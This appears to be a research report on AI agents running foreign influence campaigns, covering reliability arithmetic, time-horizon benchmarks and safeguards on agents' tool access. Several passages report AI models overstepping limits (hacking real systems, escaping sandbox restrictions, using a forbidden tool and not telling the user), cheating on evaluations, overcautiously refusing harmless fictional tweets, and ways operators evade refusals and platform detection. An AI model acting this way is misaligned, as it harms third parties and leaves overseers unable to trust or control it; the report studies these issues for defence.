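A dash means news reports of the investigation give little or no detail. Neither The Express Tribune's report nor Anadolu Agency's *Çin, İran ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla sosyal medyada etki kampanyaları yürüttüğü iddia edildi* (2026) includes a statement from X, TikTok or DeepSeek.

**Iran.** In the first half of 2026, the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted popular memes, criticised the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Meta's August report describes an Iranian network so similar that it is probably the same one. Its invented account owners claimed to live in places such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and they ran meme accounts that criticised Republicans. The network had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of those on Instagram.

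Meta says that some of the content was AI-generated but does not mention agents. It could have missed them, since it can see what an account does but not necessarily what software runs it. If the two networks are the same, the Iranian campaign was much smaller on Meta's platforms than headlines about thousands of accounts suggest. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the campaign would show that agents can do this work, but not that they let Iran do much more of it than before. However, there may have been more accounts on X and TikTok.

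Officials said that the Chinese campaign had tried similar methods, according to Anadolu Agency, but gave no details of its extent. About two weeks earlier, Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, had used the case of a Chinese bot network removed by X to discuss the monitoring capacity the United States had dismantled, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026). *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions X's removal of a network of 200,000 accounts, which may be the same network. It is not known whether either removal involved the agents in the Times investigation.

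**Israel.** Former employees of NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, founded IntelEye in Tel Aviv in 2023. Its agents replied to posts about Israel's general election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Sellek told the Times that the company does not run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta described the activity as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms.

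Posting on both sides fits Sellek's account that this was a test, since a client would normally want to help one side. But it also fits an attempt to inflame a dispute. Even if Sellek's account is true, the test involved real voters who had not agreed to take part and could not tell they were answering a machine.

There is little public information about the second Israeli company. Meta's August report describes an Israeli influence-for-hire network with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts but does not name its operator, so the company may or may not have run it. Most of the network's audiences were outside Israel, in countries such as France, Britain, Togo and Angola. Its operators invented news outlets, religious groups and activists for each country, and clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments beneath their posts. The comments were meant to make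 the posts look popular so that the platform would show them to more people. Meta mainly describes the automation of comments, and people apparently chose the identities and political messages.

### What "crude" meant

The Express Tribune reports that the campaigns were "relatively crude" but significant as a demonstration. It does not explain "crude", which could refer to the content, the coordination, failed actions or the size of the audience, and the evidence is different for each.

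The content seems to have been simple. The Iranian accounts shared memes, and IntelEye's agents left comments. The simplicity may have been deliberate, as memes are popular and easy to share. Current models can write much more than this, so the content is weak evidence of what the agents could have done.

Investigators found the coordination, but ordinary users may not have seen it. Meta says it found every network in its August report through behaviour, technical signs or links between accounts, and that these methods still work against operations that use AI. It called the Iranian network's effort to hide its origin sophisticated, so "crude" is a poor description of that effort. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Times that agents can also "blend in and look more like a human user". Meta's record covers only the networks it has found, so it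 does not show how many agents have blended in successfully.

About nine in ten of the accounts IntelEye bought did not work, which is the only reported figure that could indicate failed actions. The sellers may have supplied dead accounts, the platforms may have closed them, or the agents may have been unable to log in. Only the last would be a failure by the agents, and Sellek's published remarks are not enough to tell which happened. None of the reports describes posts that failed to appear, duplicate posts or agents that wrongly treated failed actions as successful. Such failures may have happened, but the description "crude" is not evidence that they did.

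Sellek said IntelEye's agents were not very successful at increasing engagement, though a company accused of interfering in an election has a reason to play down its results. The Iranian network did better, with about 2,600 followers per Instagram account, compared with about 800 and 400 in Meta's other two Iranian cases. Those two networks targeted Azerbaijan and several African countries, so the difference may reflect the larger American audience rather than better methods. Some followers may also have been fake, and many may have followed the accounts only for the jokes.

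### Producing content, persuading people and gaining power

DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. The title's three terms help in judging the September campaigns because an operator can succeed at one without succeeding at the others. It can publish a great deal without persuading anyone, and it can gain power by getting people to act or stay silent without changing what they believe.

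The campaigns are good evidence that agents can produce and publish content. Meta also found some use of generative AI in every influence network in its August report. Yet cheaper production has not led to a flood of posts on X. Two Six Technologies trained machine-learning models to identify fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts there for its report *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. It found that posts from these accounts fell by half between 2024 and 2026, while the number of accounts stayed between about 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. Operators were mostly reusing old accounts. The company concludes that they had not widely adopted agents for opening new ones, either because they lacked the skills or because X was well enough protected.

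This suggests that the September campaigns were unusual, at least on X. However, Two Six Technologies sells this kind of analysis, and its study can count only the accounts its models detect. The company says operators now make accounts behave more like people, so the most convincing ones may be missing. If X's 200,000 accounts were Chinese, they would far exceed the company's count, although many could have been dormant. Meta's findings are consistent with the company's. In August, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen the groups it tracks deploy agents extensively at scale, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented full automation. An Iranian network of 35 accounts would be compatible with that assessment.

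None of the coverage compares people's opinions before and after they saw the September campaigns. Better evidence on persuasion comes from research on conversations with chatbots. In a February episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discussed findings that conversational AI can shift voters' preferences between candidates and lastingly reduce belief in conspiracy theories. These findings make it harder to dismiss the idea that agents could persuade people one at a time. But a long conversation in a study gives a model time to answer a person's particular objections, whereas people usually only glance at a meme or a stranger's comment. The campaign that impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram was closer to the conversations in this research than anything described in the Times investigation.

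An operator could try to measure persuasion directly. Meta describes a Russian campaign that promoted a Kremlin envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, in the United States while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Operators could learn more from such surveys than from likes or follower counts. However, the same organisations often used leading questions and published the answers as propaganda, so their surveys probably did not measure opinion accurately.

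Persuasion may also be the wrong test. According to Jackson and Hendrix, Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. To study this, researchers including Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. They followed its fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. Searches are a suitable measure of attention because someone who looks up a rumour has spent time on it, even if they conclude that it is false. However, searches do not measure belief, and Storm-1516's effects are evidence about agents only if agents ran it.

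Agents could also do harm by crowding out other people. Readers look at only a few of the comments below a post, so a hundred generated comments can bury the real ones without convincing anyone. Platforms that promote posts with many replies may then spread the post further. Harassment is another way to gain power without persuasion. Someone who receives hundreds of hostile replies after every post may stop posting, even if neither they nor their readers believe the replies. The agent that attacked the maintainer Scott Shambaugh tried to pressure him with a single article.

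These are reasons not to assume that a campaign is harmless because it persuades no one, but they don't show that it did harm. IntelEye's agents apparently had little success even at attracting engagement, so they may not have crowded out much. The published summaries of the investigation also don't describe anyone whom the agents drove from a discussion. Researchers would need data on which comments users saw and who stopped posting to find such effects, and the platforms hold most of that data.

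### The November 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections, officials in Washington worried most that agents would be widely used to sway American voters, according to Ynet. No agent-run campaign aimed at the elections appears to have come to light by early December. Months before the vote, Meta had removed the Iranian network described in its August report.

One Russia-linked operation reached voters with AI's help. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), writes that the video was probably AI-generated and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Neither point shows that an agent planned or distributed the video. The chatbots'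 role was closer to that of the search-based systems that repeated planted stories in earlier cases.

The lack of a known agent-run campaign is only modestly reassuring, partly because fewer people are looking. DiResta points to the dismantling of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. DiResta has a stake in the argument, having helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that monitored the 2020 election. But Jackson also says the US government may have dismantled much of its monitoring capacity.

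Discovery also takes time. The Iranian accounts were active between January and June, Meta described what was probably the same network in August, and the public learned in mid-September that agents had reportedly run it. If the delay is similar, evidence of agents operating in early November might not appear until early 2027.

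## When failed actions stop a campaign

No report of an agent-run campaign so far includes a record of its failed actions. Simple arithmetic can still show when failures would stop a campaign and when they would hardly matter. The calculations below use illustrative campaign figures.

### Steps that all have to work

If a campaign depends on *n* steps in a row, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. Pass^k uses the same formula for repeated attempts at one task. With 20 steps that each have a 95% chance of success, the chain's chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

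An agent can improve on this by retrying. If it notices a share *d* of its failures and retries each of those once, a step succeeds with chance

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

| How the agent handles failures | Chance per step | Chance for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never retries | 0.95 | 36% |
| Notices every failure and retries once | 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 | 95% |
| Notices half and retries once | 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.95 = 0.97375 | 59% |

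More retries barely help when an agent misses half of its failures, because it doesn't retry the ones it misses. Even unlimited retries would raise the last figure only from 58.7% to 59.5%. Noticing 90% of failures and retrying each once would raise it to 86%. Kraishan's trials suggest that older models could plausibly notice 90% of explicit errors and half of the wrong values that look believable.

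### Posts that can fail one by one

In most distribution work, each action can succeed even if others fail. If an agent tries to publish 1,000 posts and each attempt has a 95% chance of success, about 950 will appear, usually give or take 14. The chance that all 1,000 appear is practically zero, but the campaign doesn't need them all. Similarly, IntelEye could operate even though most of the accounts it bought did not work.

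Real campaigns combine the two patterns, so the effect of a failed step depends on whether the accounts share it. If setup takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed about 77% of the time. A campaign that goes through them once for all its accounts has a 23% chance of publishing nothing. If each of 1,000 accounts goes through them separately, about 774 will be ready to post. The average number of ready accounts is the same in both cases, but only a campaign that sets up its accounts separately can count on getting close to it.

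METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. By that reasoning, posting for a month is a short task repeated many times. The long task in a campaign is to study an audience, choose a message, read the reaction and revise the plan. An early mistake in that process affects everything after it.

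### Errors shared by every account

The figure of "950, give or take 14" holds only if posts fail independently. If one model runs every account from one plan, the posts may fail together, as when agents in the AI Village believed that contacts o3 had invented were real.

Let *ρ* be the correlation between the outcomes of any two posts, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For *m* posts, the standard deviation of the number that succeed is

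√( *m* *p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*m* − 1) *ρ*] )

If a campaign attempts 1,000 posts and each has a 95% chance of succeeding, the standard deviation of the number that succeed is about 7 when the correlation between posts, *ρ*, is 0, and 69 when *ρ* is 0.1. The average is 950 in both cases, but with the small correlation, the share of posts that succeed varies about as much as it would with only ten independent posts. When *ρ* is 1, all the posts succeed or fail together, so one campaign in twenty fails completely.

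Tests suggest that a model's errors repeat. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined METR's data on 228 tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), it found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

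This also makes retries less useful than the table suggests. Suppose the agent detects every failure, but half of them would recur on every retry. The 20-step chain then succeeds about 59% of the time, no better than when half of the failures are silent. But an agent that detects a failure can try another method or ask a person for help.

Correlated failures can help the operator. If each step fails 5% of the time, a 20-step chain succeeds 36% of the time when failures are independent, but 95% of the time when they all occur in the same 5% of runs. Correlated failures therefore mainly threaten campaigns that rely on many accounts to make up for individual failures.

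### The risk of exposure

A failed post usually costs one post, but a mistake that reveals the network can cost all of it. If each action has a chance *r* of doing so, the network survives *m* actions with chance (1 − *r*)^*m*:

- With a 0.1% chance per action, it survives 1,000 actions 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37% of the time.
- With a 0.01% chance, it survives them 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 90% of the time.

A post can reach readers even if others fail, but the network stays hidden only if no post gives it away.

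Better reliability can improve a campaign's chance of avoiding exposure more than it increases its output. Suppose a campaign takes 1,000 actions, 5% of them go wrong, and 2% of those errors reveal the network, so each action has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. If the agent improves until only 0.5% of actions go wrong, successful posts rise from 950 to 995, or about 5%, while the chance of completing all 1,000 actions without exposure rises from 37% to 90%.

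Some errors are more dangerous than others, and that calculation doesn't account for the difference. A comment that names the client does more damage than a hundred missing likes. If the improved agent's remaining errors are ten times as likely to reveal the network, the risk is back at 0.1% and the operator is no safer than before.

Actions that work as intended can also expose a network, for example through the links between accounts that Meta looks for. Even an agent that never makes a mistake leaves such evidence, and it leaves more as it publishes more. If ordinary activity adds another 0.1% risk per action, the same tenfold cut in errors raises the chance of survival only from 14% to 33%.

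The arithmetic also holds only if one slip ends the whole campaign. In practice, a platform may find some accounts and miss others, as Meta apparently did when it removed most of the accounts linked to IntelEye. If the campaign loses only the account that slipped, a 0.1% risk per action means losing about one account over 1,000 actions.

### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

The idea that long work fails because it has more steps also appears in research on long tasks. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, has agents attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the curve predicts it will complete half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

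METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the length of task at which success is 80%:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both from the data, so its method doesn't fix the ratio between the two horizons in advance.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation that does fix it. Each minute of human working time carries the same chance of a fatal error, called a constant hazard. Success then decays like a radioactive element:

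chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

This works like the 20-step chain, with time in place of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a half-life of 13.5 steps and an 80% horizon of 4.3 steps, and the ratio of the horizon to the half-life is also 0.32. Ord suggested that long tasks may work this way because they consist of many subtasks in sequence and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

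### Checking the prediction

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six recent models from METR's data, last updated in May 2026. The table compares the 80% horizons with those Ord's formula would give.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | METR's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min | 0.19 |
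| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 186 min | 0.18 |

All six models fall short of the prediction. The margins of error are wide and include the predicted figure for four of the models, but chance alone would probably not put all six below it. The curve may explain part of the gap, because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR found that these failures distort the curve's fit. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to one model, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would roughly triple.

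METR's older tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A third of that would be about nine hours, while the ratios in the table would give 2.5 to 6 hours.

Cheating can greatly distort measurements of an agent's time horizon. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on one for GPT-5.6 Sol, with estimates of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. An operator who sees only an agent's claimed results could also mistake cheating for success. For example, an agent told to raise engagement might meet its target with likes from its own accounts.

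Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

chance of success = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*)

The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1 and declines if *κ* is below 1. Hamilton found that *κ* was below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put *κ* near 0.6 for most models. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/0.6) = 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is much closer to METR's figures than the 0.32 times that a constant hazard gives.

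The correction makes agents look less reliable on short tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about 10 minutes, but a *κ* of 0.6 implies it only on tasks under 40 seconds. METR's own curve gives a third estimate, and Ord notes that the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20 though they fit the data about equally well. Campaigns consist largely of short actions repeated many times, so an operator would most need to know the task lengths at which agents reach these high success rates. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon confidently.

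### Why the error rate is not fixed

The measured hazard can decline over time even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten. The combined hazard starts at about 0.38 an hour and falls to about 0.10 after five hours, although the hazard within each task stays constant, because most of the attempts still running are at the easier tasks. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. All six models in the table meet that condition.

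Repeated runs also provide evidence about whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding at a task four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the usual one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this implies that the hazard rises during a task, provided the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

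Zhao's own experiments suggest that a model's accuracy on the early steps of a task may depend on how long the whole task is. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked through chains of calculations in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers the model had to read. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

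If agents in a campaign behave similarly, *p* falls as *n* grows. A 40-step chain succeeds 13% of the time when each step has a 95% chance of success, but 5% of the time if the longer input lowers that chance to 93%. Starting afresh from notes, as agents in the AI Village do, keeps the input short, but errors in the notes carry over. Stronger models may also lose less accuracy than the two Zhao tested.

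The rate also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of agents used inside the company. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. Difficulty also doesn't always rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

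A chain of steps can fail every time if an agent's errors are concentrated in one step. If the agent always completes 19 steps and can never complete the twentieth, its average success rate is 95%, but the chain always fails unless a person takes over that step.

Performance on real work may be far below these benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from METR's data to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, then compares this with data from OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gap depends on his extrapolation, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the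 evaluations AI designed for them useful. Choosing a campaign's message is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug, because no automatic test can check whether the agent chose well.

### What operators gain from reliability

Much of the benefit of a reliable agent comes from needing less supervision. At 10,000 actions a day, an agent with a 95% success rate leaves 500 failures. If a person spends five minutes on each, they take about 42 hours of work a day. At 99.9%, the agent leaves 10 failures, which take 50 minutes. One person could then run a campaign that would otherwise need a team, but only if the agent reports its failures, because nobody works on unreported ones until someone discovers the damage.

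An unreliable agent can still do harm. If each action has a 0.1% chance of exposing the campaign, and exposure ends it, a campaign of 1,000 planned actions carries out about 632 of them on average. Removing the accounts doesn't undo any effect of posts that people have already read.

Low success rates are also less of an obstacle when one success is enough. If a hoax has a 5% chance of fooling any one target, it has a 64% chance of fooling at least one of 20 independent targets. The calculation is the same as for the earlier chain, except that 0.95²⁰ is now the chance that every attempt fails. Dark Clark, though run by people, owed its high rating for spread to one hoax.

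Some harm comes from the errors themselves. An agent may accuse the wrong person or invent a supporter, as the AI Village agents did. Such mistakes don't help the operator, but the person named in the post still has to deal with them.

### Stopping and tracing a faulty campaign

Errors can expose a campaign, but they can also make it harder to shut down. An instruction to stop can fail like any other action. If an operator sends it to 200 agents and it works 95% of the time, ten continue, and if those failures go unreported, the operator believes all 200 have stopped. An agent might also open a second account after its first attempt times out, and never record the first. Posts scheduled far ahead, like the Bangladeshi network's videos, can keep appearing after the operator has lost interest.

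Mistakes can make attribution, the work of finding out who is responsible, easier or harder. A post that repeats the operator's instructions would reveal the campaign's aim, and a message sent from the wrong account may link two accounts that had seemed unrelated. But investigators also consider whom a campaign helps, which is a less reliable clue if its agents misunderstand their goal or accept instructions from strangers, as some did in *Agents of Chaos*. An operator can also blame a malfunction for something they told the agent to do, and the public record could not rule this out for MJ Rathbun's article. Payment records and login data are better evidence in such cases, because they don't depend on whether the agent did what its operator wanted.

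## Safeguards on tool access

Before an agent's post reaches anyone, a model must write the tool call, a harness must carry it out and a platform must accept it. Developers, users and platforms can each add safeguards at the step they control. Most of these safeguards work better against accidents than against people running influence operations, who can choose another model or switch off any check on their own computers. Platforms' defences apply whatever software runs an account, so they matter most against an operator with an open-weight model.

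### Who controls each safeguard

An operator who uses a hosted model sends every request to its developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer can train the model to refuse, search the requests for misuse and close the account. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer gets no record of the requests. An honest user, such as the town clerk with a notice to publish, wants the safeguards to work. The danger for that user is that the agent makes a mistake or obeys an instruction hidden in a web page.

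| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Operator with a hosted model | Operator with an open-weight model | Honest user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model carries out a harmful request | Stops most open requests, fewer disguised ones | The operator can train it away | Helps only if a hijacker asks for something harmful |
| Limited permissions | The agent acts outside its task | The operator sets them | The operator sets them | Strong protection if software enforces them |
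| Human approval | The agent makes an irreversible mistake | The operator approves the harmful post | The operator approves the harmful post | Catches visible errors |
| Rate limits | One error repeats many times | Extra accounts get around them | Only platforms' limits apply | Limit the damage before someone notices |
| Logs | Nobody knows what the agent did | The developer can search for misuse | Only the operator and the platforms have records | Show what needs correcting |
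| Checks on tool results and calls | The agent obeys hidden text or makes a dangerous call | Can protect the operator's agents from hijacking | Optional | Strong but incomplete protection |
| Account enforcement by developers | The same person keeps misusing a model | Interrupts the work | No account to close | Little benefit, and a risk of wrongful bans |
| Platform defences | Fake or coordinated accounts | Raise the cost | Raise the cost | Can block honest automation |

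### Refusals of harmful tasks

A model with access to a browser and a set of accounts can still refuse to misuse them. Anthropic tests this with 112 malicious computer-use tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions can't affect anyone. The tasks involve surveillance, producing and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Anthropic runs them without the extra safeguards in its products, so the results show which tasks the model itself refuses.

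A separate test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones that might look suspicious, such as checking a website for weaknesses. The table shows the results Anthropic reported in September 2026.

| Model | Malicious computer tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Legitimate coding requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|
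| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.71% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Opus 5 refused an average of 105 of the 112 computer tasks (about 94%), and Mythos 5.1 refused 96. In the coding test, however, Opus 5 refused least often of the four models, so a model's refusal rate in one setting poorly predicts its rate in another. Opus 5's lead on computer tasks may matter little for influence operations, because most of its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which refused 81.70%, came from tasks that involved compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

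Newer models do not always refuse malicious requests more often. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model compared, but refused malicious requests least often. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

An operator who gets a refusal can try again, but the average acceptance rate of 14.3% doesn't show whether that would help. If Mythos 5.1 had a 14.3% chance of accepting any given task on each attempt, ten attempts would get at least one acceptance 79% of the time (1 − 0.857¹⁰). If it always accepted the same 16 tasks and never the other 96, repeating a request would achieve nothing. In either case, a run of refusals from one account gives the developer a reason to look at that account.

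Disguising a request often works better than repeating it. Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 299 of 300 single requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. In longer conversations where a simulated user gradually escalated, it responded appropriately only 90% of the time. One user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals included a description of how someone could compile one.

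Refusing the harmless-looking parts of a campaign can block disguised requests, but it also turns away people with good reasons to ask. Opus 5 declined to write tweets in which fictional people reacted to a debate, because the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing. A novelist or a teacher could want the same tweets. Anthropic's simulated campaigns, which the released models refused, don't raise this problem.

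None of these safeguards restrains an operator who has trained the refusals out of an open-weight model, as some operators in the September 2026 investigation reportedly did. Refusals also don't prevent honest mistakes. An agent asked to publish a meeting notice has no reason to refuse, but it may still get the date wrong.

### Permissions and where to enforce them

Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent mistakes that refusals would not. The clerk's agent needs to read the calendar and publish to one account. If its harness offers no tool for private messages or other accounts, the agent can't send the notice to a stranger by mistake.

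Several incidents in 2026 show the risk of giving an agent more access than its task requires. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The rate would probably be much lower for office work, because a hacking exercise encourages aggressive behaviour. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

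In other tests, people thought they had limited the agent's access but hadn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, leaving that statement in the prompt as the only safeguard.

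Even a correct instruction gives weaker protection than a limit built into the software. In one case Anthropic found, Opus 5 was clearly told not to fetch web pages through the command line, but it did so after the approved tool failed and didn't tell the user. An earlier version tried to get around a sandbox's network restrictions to search the web, but the request failed because the sandbox lacked the weakness it tried to exploit. Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety checks and network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. Such attempts are rare for one user but could add up across millions of actions.

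Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits set for it. This makes accidents less likely, but a user still can't know in advance which limit an agent will ignore. Software limits can also fail. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, though Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

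The combination of permissions matters as well as their number. Anthropic warns that any agent able to both read private data and act for its user is exposed to prompt injection. One safeguard is to have one agent read the inbox and another publish, with neither able to do both. But if the first agent passes a summary to the second, the summary can contain a false claim or hidden instruction. Agents in the AI Village misled each other in much the same way without any attacker.

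Permissions do little to safeguard against an influence operation, because the operator decides what the agent can do and will give it every account the campaign needs.

### Human approval and rate limits

Human approval is most useful for actions that can't be undone. An agent can search a calendar or rewrite a draft without harm, but someone may read a published post or sent email before it is corrected. The person approving a post needs to see the exact text, the account it will appear on and where its facts came from. If they see only a request to use the publishing tool, they can't tell whether the agent has chosen the wrong account.

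Approval also happens too early to catch silent failures, so someone or something still has to check the account afterwards.

The AI Village requires a person to approve outreach, which works because the agents write to few people. Approving 10,000 actions at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. People who see that many requests will probably start approving them without reading, so it makes sense to require approval only for irreversible actions.

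An operator running a campaign would approve the harmful posts. Approving them would add some labour, but neither a developer nor a platform can easily check that the approval came from a person rather than another program.

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take before someone notices a problem. Suppose the clerk's agent keeps failing to find its post in the account's list and publishes it again every ten seconds. If nobody checks for eight hours, it publishes 2,880 copies. With a limit of five posts an hour, it publishes 40, few enough for the clerk to delete by hand.

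Platforms usually apply rate limits to each account, which makes them weaker against an operation with many accounts. Under a limit of five posts per account per day, 1,000 accounts can still publish 5,000 posts a day. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum score despite rate limits. On real platforms, the limits at least force an operator to get and maintain more accounts, each of which may expose the network.

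### Logs and account enforcement

A log of tool calls and results shows what an agent did, which is safer than relying on the agent's own report. If a notice went to the wrong account, the clerk can use the log to find which post to remove. The log can also help settle who was responsible, which the public record could not settle for MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh. The harness or another system needs to keep the log, because an agent that can edit its own record can introduce errors into it.

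A problem can be recorded in a log and still go unnoticed. After discovering that its models might have reached the internet during hacking tests, Anthropic used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

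Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed something, though Claude could have overlooked a case. Even with full access to its own records, Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. Investigators of an influence operation usually have only part of the record, which is divided among model developers, platforms and the operator.

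Developers also use records of requests to decide which accounts to close. Closing an account interrupts an operation but may not end it. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, had 29 Claude accounts. Operators can also move to another company, so it helps when companies share tips, as OpenAI did with Anthropic about the Kenyan operation.

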